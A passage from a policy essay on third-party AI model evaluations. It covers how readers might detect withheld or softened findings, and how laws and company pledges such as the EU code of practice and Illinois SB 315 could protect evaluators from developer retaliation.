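In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why buyers should take a seller's silence as bad news. Suppose five developers have models with safety ratings of one, two, three, four and five stars. Each can publish its rating or keep quiet, but cannot lie about it. If all five kept quiet, customers would assume each model had the average rating of three stars, so the developers with four and five stars would gain by publishing. Customers would then expect two stars from the silent ones, so the developer with three stars would publish too. That would lower the expected rating of the remaining two to 1.5 stars, so the developer with two stars would also publish. Only the developer with one star would stay silent, and customers could infer its rating.

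The argument holds only if customers know that every developer has a rating, and in AI testing they often don't. Under its confidentiality policy, METR keeps secret even which developer it is working with on an unreleased model, so outsiders and most of METR's own staff might never notice a missing report. The silent exit in METR's 2026 pilot had a similar effect.

A numerical example shows how much this matters. Suppose tests of this kind produce an adverse finding 20% of the time, and the evaluator publishes half of its adverse reports and 90% of its benign ones. If readers know that a test took place and no report appears, the chance that the finding was adverse is

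(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 56%

The missing report has nearly tripled the chance of a problem. But if the evaluator tests only some models and keeps secret which ones, most models without a report may never have had a test, and readers can infer much less:

| Share of models the evaluator tests | Chance of a problem when no report appears |
|---|---|
| All | 56% |
| 90% | 42% |
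| 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 21% |

When half of all models go untested, the absence of a report barely changes the original 20% estimate. A developer that wants to hide a bad result therefore benefits when all other tests, including those of its rivals, are kept secret.

The inference also depends on how often evaluators publish benign reports. If a busy evaluator publishes only half of its reports, whether benign or adverse, a missing report leaves the chance of a problem at 20%. If Leicht is right about the appeal of dramatic findings, an evaluator might publish 90% of its adverse reports and only half of its benign ones. A missing report would then lower the chance of a problem to about 5%. It therefore helps to know whether an evaluator regularly publishes dull, reassuring results. If it does, there is more reason to worry when it publishes nothing about a model it is known to have tested.

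METR's list has no evaluation report on any Claude model between April 2025 and September 2026, although Anthropic released several models in that time. This gap could easily mislead readers, because METR published several critical reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports in those months and seems to have changed the kind of work it did. Readers who suspect a missing report should first check whether the evaluator covered the same subject elsewhere, including in the developer's system card.

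Evaluators could reveal little and still help readers notice when findings are withheld. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedding evaluators, describe disclosure ranging from nothing, to a bare statement that a review took place, to a detailed report. Even the bare statement would let readers know that findings exist. They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, and readers would notice if one were missing. They also point to an Illinois law, SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. Readers then know that an audit is due, whatever the developer thinks of the result.

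Readers can also seldom infer an unpublished finding from a repair, such as a suddenly tightened filter. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for companies' responses to 179 significant risks that outsiders had already made public. For 86% of these risks, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented and attributed to the finding. If developers so rarely connect repairs to published findings, they are unlikely to do so for unpublished ones.

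### Registers and records requests

A public register like the one a government institute could keep would also be useful for private evaluators, especially if they registered each test before they knew the result. Each entry would give the question, the main measurements and the result that would count as alarming. For an unreleased model, the register could show only an entry number and a date until the launch, and the full entry afterward. Readers could then see whether an evaluator had replaced an embarrassing measurement with one that made the model look better.

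The register has to be public because outsiders cannot check a conclusion against unpublished thresholds, like those OpenAI said it had for gpt-oss.

Evaluators sometimes abandon a registered test for good reasons, such as the model being faulty or the developer delivering it late. A dated explanation would be convincing if written before the results came in, and less so if written afterwards.

Government institutes are also subject to freedom of information laws, so anyone can request records such as drafts. A draft blunter than the published report would be about the best evidence of softening an outsider could get. These laws don't cover METR and other private evaluators, though a government institute may hold some of their correspondence.

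A recent American case suggests that such requests will often fail. On September 1, 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of interest in the first 132 pages released was blacked out. On October 30, the government withheld all 30 records it had found for a narrower request (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*). It cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and internal deliberations and legal advice.

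Protect Democracy asked for a policy rather than an evaluator's drafts, but officials could well use the exemption for internal deliberations to refuse a request for drafts too. Another exemption protects companies' confidential business information.

British requesters face similar obstacles. In June 2026 the UK's information regulator, the ICO, upheld the Home Office's refusal to release information about its evaluation of AI tools for processing asylum applications. *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) accepted the arguments that the information concerned the formulation of policy and that someone had provided it in confidence. AISI could try the confidentiality argument for anything a developer had told it privately.

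Even a failed request can reveal that a document exists. In the American lawsuit, the government had to supply an index describing each record it withheld, which revealed a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026. A similar index for an evaluation might show that staff had finished a 40-page report in March, although the public saw only a two-page summary in June. The extra pages could be technical appendices, so the requester would next ask for the contents page.

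### Retests by outsiders

A group with no special access can repeat a test on the public product and compare the results, but few do. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result.

When several organisations reported results on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Ordinary differences in prompts and settings could cause such gaps, so a worse result in one retest is poor evidence that the first evaluator softened or withheld findings.

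Retests that consistently differ from the original results in one direction are better evidence. If neither evaluator is biased, about half of all retests should come out worse for the developer. The chance that at least 15 of 20 would do so is about 2%, so luck would be an unlikely explanation for that result.

Even if a retest finds more problems than the original report did, the report may not have been softened. Later testers have better tools and often bigger budgets, so they tend to find more. But developers may have added safeguards before release, so testers of the public product may find less. To allow for these differences, researchers could also retest models that were evaluated by groups with no access to lose. If those groups' reports turn out just as mild compared with the retests, better tools are the likely cause. However, retests can only reveal results that were too favourable,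 so they would not catch an evaluator that measured everything correctly but put the worst result where few readers would see it.

### Measuring self-censorship directly

Only evaluators know why they dropped a sentence. A survey could ask them, "In the past two years, have you weakened or left out a finding you believed was sound, mainly because of how a developer might react?" Many would hesitate to answer truthfully, because they could lose their reputation as well as their access if a "yes" leaked.

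Randomised response gets around this by hiding each person's answer. Everyone tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but researchers can still estimate the share of people who have held something back. If that share is π and a proportion λ of all answers are "yes", then

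λ = ½ + ½π, so π = 2λ − 1

If 60 of 100 evaluators answer "yes", the estimate is 20%. Only a third of those 60 would have weakened a finding, so a "yes" does little to expose any one of them.

The coin makes the estimate much less precise. With 100 people, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 39%. A direct question would have a margin of about eight points if everyone answered it honestly. Researchers would need about 370 people to reduce the coin method's margin to ten points, but there may be far fewer people than that working on unreleased models.

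Another method, the list experiment, would need an even larger field of evaluators. Researchers give half the respondents a list of harmless statements, such as "I have missed a deadline", and the other half the same list plus a statement about the sensitive behaviour. Respondents report only how many statements apply to them, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates how common the behaviour is. If answers typically differ from the average by about one statement, a margin of error of ten percentage points requires more than 1,500 respondents.

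Surveys also miss people who do not realise that they hold back, but an experiment could detect some of this effect. Researchers would give every participant the same invented test results and ask for a one-page public summary. They would tell a random half that the developer will decide who tests its next model, and the other half that a regulator will. Judges would then score how serious each summary made the problem sound, without knowing what its writer had been told. Because participants would be assigned at random and see the same results, a consistent difference between the groups would be hard to explain by the model, the evidence or the evaluators' temperament. The main weakness is that nobody would lose real access, so the experiment would probably understate the effect.

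Researchers could also study more real reports than METR's 15. The Belfer Center study did not test for softening, but it collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and classed 211 of them as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer. Researchers could record whether each report's authors had private access and whether the developer reviewed the text, then compare reports on the same model. Independent evaluators might still choose to test models they already distrust, and authors with private access might have tested a version that the developer later repaired. Even so, with hundreds of reports, researchers could compare the tone of findings whose measured results are equally serious, whereas three reports on Chinese models are too few for that comparison.

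## Protecting evaluators who publish criticism

Readers who can tell that an evaluator softened a report still can't recover what it left out. Lawmakers and developers can reduce evaluators' incentive to soften their criticism by limiting what a developer may do to a critic. A developer can punish or silence an evaluator in four main ways: suing it, suspending its account, not inviting it to test the next model, or blocking the text of its report.

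These threats affect different evaluators. An academic who tests the public version of ChatGPT could lose their account but does not need an invitation from OpenAI. METR needs OpenAI to invite it back, but it is unlikely to be sued over a text that OpenAI has approved. A protection that helps one may therefore do nothing for the other.

### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) proposed that AI companies make two promises to people who test their released products in good faith. A legal safe harbour would protect testers from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts.

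Safety researchers need the legal promise because the terms of service of popular AI systems forbid much of their work, such as bypassing a model's safeguards. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets a company sue people who use its computers without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue people who get around technical protections. Under the proposal, the company would treat good-faith testing as authorised, make no claim under the copyright act, and waive any terms of service that prohibit the research.

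In return, researchers would have to report faults promptly, keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), avoid harming users, and stop if they came across someone's private data.

Longpre and colleagues' most important condition is that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved that power in their existing safe harbours for security research. A company with that power could promise never to sue researchers who act in good faith, then decide that a particular critic had not. The promise would also cover only civil claims, because a company can't waive criminal law. Someone who tests whether an image generator will produce illegal pictures may commit a crime if it does, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to protect that kind of testing.

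A company can also shut out a researcher by closing their account, without going to court. Under the technical safe harbour, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would reinstate any it had wrongly suspended. It would also promise not to limit research for being "against the interests of our company". Good-faith research is hard to identify, however, because a researcher and a criminal may type the same prompt.

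Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities, nonprofits or a government research programme decide who gets a research account. Each would have its own access keys, so an AI company could trace misuse to the responsible body and hold it accountable. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for Meta's social media data. A company could still exclude critics by working with only a few friendly bodies, so the proposal would have the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which shares computing resources with researchers, help choose them.

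A company that wants to keep choosing which researchers get access could let them appeal its decisions instead. It would publish its criteria, answer within a fixed time and give reasons, and ideally an independent reviewer would check the decision. Appeals protect researchers less than giving up that choice would, because a researcher who wins may already have lost weeks of a study.

### Evidence of fear, and what companies changed

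Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most details to keep the researchers anonymous. In the case they described, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. The lost subscriptions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars. Midjourney also changed its terms to threaten suspension or legal action over such research.

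Longpre et al. base their account of how fear affects researchers' choices on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. Some researchers might pick a milder attack, or test a model's text output instead of its more provocative images. Others might show their findings only to close contacts. Many waited to see what happened to the first person who tried a method. The discussions left out anyone whom the risk had deterred completely, as Longpre et al. acknowledge, so they may understate the problem. But the participants also wanted a safe harbour, which may have led them to overstate it. The discussions are good evidence that chilling occurs among people who test public AI products, but they don't show how common it is, because nobody counted how often it happened.

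Before the proposal was published, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. The closest thing to wider adoption came in 2025, when several developers signed the EU's code of practice.

This kind of safe harbour would not help METR much with unreleased models. The proposal covers only products already on the market, and a developer that kept both promises could still choose who tests its next model.

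### What the EU code promises

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on evaluators, and Meta declined to sign. Companies that don't sign must find another way to show that they comply.

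The chapter, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has separate rules for testing before and after a model's release. After release, a company must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for assessing applications. It also promises that it "will not take any legal or technical retaliation against the independent external evaluators" because of their testing or what they publish.

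Evaluators keep this protection as long as they don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing faults. Under that procedure, the company "cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days" unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would make the danger materially worse. The clause does not specify who decides whether a longer delay is necessary. Even so, a signatory has promised much of what Longpre and colleagues wanted.

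The rules for testing before release are stronger on access but weaker on retaliation. A company must have qualified outside evaluators test the model and must give them access, time and resources to the same standard as for its own testing teams. It may skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. This part of the code doesn't ban retaliation or require the company to publish its selection criteria. The company must explain its choice of evaluator to the EU's AI Office, but it could replace METR with another qualified evaluator after a harsh report.

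METR might argue that this was "technical retaliation", a phrase the code's glossary does not define. The phrase would surely cover suspending an account or slowing a connection. It less naturally covers failing to invite an evaluator to test a different model, especially as the ban appears among the rules on released products. The argument might still succeed, because signatories agreed to interpret the code in light of its purpose.

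The code gives evaluators a way to reach the regulator. Companies must send the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators who tested a model before release, in a way that lets the evaluators "maintain control over the publication of their findings". Companies must also describe the access they provided, or have the evaluators describe it directly to the office, so an evaluator who got only three days could tell the regulator. But the duty to share reports is subject to existing confidentiality agreements, so it would not override a contract that requires the developer's approval before publication.

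### What the AI Office can enforce

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the AI Act lets the office demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

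These powers protect outside evaluators only indirectly. The code is voluntary, so the office would have to fine a company for breaching the act, not for breaking a promise to METR. If a developer replaced a critic with a weak evaluator, the office could argue that the developer no longer assessed its risks properly. That argument would be much harder to make if the replacement was competent.

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened two channels that an evaluator could use. According to 高, any person or company can complain about a suspected breach, and people who work with AI providers can use a confidential whistleblowing tool. This second group seems to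 include outside testers. However, a tester who used the tool would be informing a regulator, and the public might never hear about the finding.

The power to demand access is more useful, because the office can test a model without waiting for an invitation. But the office is short of staff, so it will probably need outside evaluators for much of its technical evidence, and most of them still rely on developers for access. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI Safety unit.

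### Illinois's audit law

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the audits start a year later. It covers developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

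The audit is narrower than METR's evaluations. Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the developer has followed it and met the law's reporting requirements. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. The auditor does not have to test a model, and can truthfully report that a developer followed its own rules even if those rules are lenient.

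Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer picks the auditor, who must be competent, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

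Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions", and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The law does not give the auditor a right to publish its own version.

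A developer that fails to publish faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could discourage a developer from writing a favorable summary of a highly critical audit.

The law's audit rules don't stop a developer from dismissing an auditor for criticism. A developer must retain an auditor every year, but it can hire a different one after a harsh report without giving a reason. Readers may notice the change, because each report must list the people who worked on the audit and carry the lead auditor's signature. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and the act gives private parties, including dismissed auditors, no right to sue. X switched auditors after a critical report under the EU's Digital Services Act, and an AI developer in Illinois could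 do the same.

### Whistleblower laws and outside evaluators

The Illinois law bars developers from punishing "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, for reporting certain dangers or violations to the authorities. Its definitions closely follow those in California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's whistleblower clauses also protect a developer's own employees.

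Neither law therefore covers outside evaluators. A METR researcher may work in Anthropic's offices with much the same access as its staff, but doesn't work for Anthropic. Nathan Labenz, an unpaid volunteer when OpenAI removed him from its red team, would not have been covered either.

According to LegiScan, SB 315 also amends Illinois's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for reporting violations in good faith. That act covers employers and their workers, so it might help a tester whose own firm punished them for speaking up, but it would do little to stop a developer from dropping the firm.

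Legislators could extend these clauses to contractors and invited testers. The EU code offers a possible model in one of its examples of a healthy risk culture, a company that doesn't retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities information acquired through work for the company. Such a clause would protect evaluators who report a finding to the authorities, but those who publish the same finding would need separate protection.

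### The federal bills

Congress had not passed a law on access to frontier models by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the main proposals, including Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Neither would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audits.

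The SAFE AI Act draft goes further on access by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, so they would not need to please a developer to get access. But officials can also stop reports, as CAISI's staff found in 2026, so the evaluators would need a separate right to publish. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Under both proposals, the access Transformer describes belongs to the government, so a private evaluator would probably benefit only if the regulator brought it in.

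Most of these measures leave the developer free to decide whom to invite next:

| Measure | Lawsuit | Account suspension | Loss of the next invitation | Veto over the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour, where a company adopts it | Gone for good-faith tests of released products, except criminal cases | Less likely, with an appeal | Remains | None on public testing, though the tester may have to wait about 90 days |
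| EU code, after release | Signatories promise not to sue | Signatories promise not to suspend | Remains, though selection criteria are public | Limited to 30 business days, with exceptions |
| EU code, before release | No specific protection | No specific protection | Remains | Depends on the contract |
| Illinois SB 315 | No specific protection | The auditor has a right to materials during the audit | Remains | The developer must publish but may redact |
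| Whistleblower clauses in Illinois and California | Remains for outsiders | Remains for outsiders | Remains for outsiders | Remains for outsiders |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Unlikely against government staff | Government staff would work inside the company | Gone for government staff, remains for others | The government may hold one |

### Taking the next invitation out of the developer's hands

Lawmakers could require developers to give access to any qualified evaluator. Interface, a European think tank, proposed part of this for the EU code. Outside assessment would be the default, developers would be exempt only after a four-week search for an evaluator had failed, and evaluators would be accredited under the AI Office's oversight. The code includes a search of about four weeks, but the developer still chooses among qualified evaluators.

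A lottery, rather than the developer, could choose which evaluators get access to a new model. Suppose there are six accredited evaluators and two places for each new model. If the developer chooses, suppose an evaluator with a mild record has a 70% chance of an invitation and one with a critical record has a 20% chance. In a lottery both would have a 33% chance, so publishing criticism wouldn't reduce an evaluator's chance of access. However, the mild evaluator would lose more than half of its expected access, and the public might lose the expertise of a team that knows the company well. Drawing lots for several releases at a time would preserve some of that expertise.

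Equal disclosure would work more like Regulation Fair Disclosure. A developer that gave one outside evaluator an early version, a longer test or the model's raw reasoning would have to offer the same to every qualified evaluator. The American regulation exempts people who sign confidentiality agreements, but this rule would have to cover evaluators who sign them. It would stop a developer from rewarding a favoured evaluator with better access, but the developer could comply by giving every evaluator only a rushed week of testing.

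A less burdensome reform is to require public notice when access ends. American securities rules already require this when a listed company changes its financial auditor. The company must report the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts, and the former auditor writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's version. An AI developer could file a similar notice, with a reply from the evaluator. The rule would also have to apply when a developer releases a new model without inviting an evaluator that tested the last one, because access usually lapses without anyone formally ending it.

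Developers could also adopt a standing rule that evaluators get each model at the same time as employees outside the core development team. A company could then delay an evaluator only by delaying its own staff. The rule would also cover dangers from internal use before a release, as in the Hugging Face break-in. The EU code gives outside evaluators resources to the same standard as internal testers, but it doesn't tie their access to the date staff start using a model.

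| Design | What a displeased developer could still do |
|---|---|
| Access for any qualified evaluator | Lobby for a definition of "qualified" that excludes critics, or be slow to answer questions |
| Equal disclosure | Give every evaluator less |
| Public notice | Drop the critic and give a plausible reason |
| Access tied to internal use | Keep a model within a small team, or choose a different evaluator |

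None of these four designs gives the evaluator control over what it publishes. Even if an evaluator had guaranteed access, the developer could still block a blunt report if the contract required its approval. The rules would also need to include a right to publish, like those in the better access agreements.

### Objections

Security is the most serious objection, because every extra evaluator is another possible leak. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking something important, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five evaluators and 18% with 20. That is a good reason to limit how many people see a model's internals, but not to let the developer pick them. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), by the British defence think tank RUSI, sets out a matrix of access types, risks and controls that could help a regulator decide how much security each kind of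 access needs. RUSI cautions that its list of risks is not exhaustive, so any rule should let a developer cut off access immediately after a suspected breach, with an independent reviewer deciding within days whether to restore it.

Workload is a weaker objection for the largest developers than for small ones. Engineers have to prepare models and answer evaluators' questions, and repeating this separately for 20 groups would waste a lot of their time. The EU code reduces this burden somewhat by requiring an "adequate number" of evaluators, not all who apply, and by letting smaller companies ask the AI Office for support. A shared technical setup would also save developers from preparing each test from scratch.

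Developers may respond to stronger protection by inviting fewer evaluators, which could leave the public worse off. Suppose a model has a serious fault that any one evaluator finds 45% of the time, independently of the others. If a developer invites three evaluators who each publish only half of what they find, the public has about a 53% chance of hearing of the fault. If a new rule leads evaluators to publish everything they find, but the developer then invites only one, the chance falls to 45%. With two such evaluators it would be about 70%. In practice, evaluators often look for the same faults, so each extra evaluator adds less than in this example.

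The objection is strongest in the United States, where testing before release is largely voluntary. A law requiring a minimum number of evaluators would answer it. The EU code requires outside testing, but a developer can avoid it by classifying a new model as similar to an older one, so the AI Office would have to check claims of similarity.

The last objection is that evaluators would come to depend on government instead of developers. If a government office accredited them, they might hesitate to criticise its decisions, or a model its ministers wanted to promote. Developers might also gain influence over the office, since they have far more staff and lobbyists. CAISI's troubles in 2026 show that the danger from government is real.

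Lawmakers could make accreditation harder to abuse by requiring the accrediting office to judge evaluators only on published tests of competence and security. The office would have to give reasons for refusing or removing an evaluator, and a court could review them. Evaluators could also have a choice of accrediting bodies, so that no single official could exclude them. A regulator would still have some power over its critics, but unlike a developer, it would have to defend its use of that power in public.
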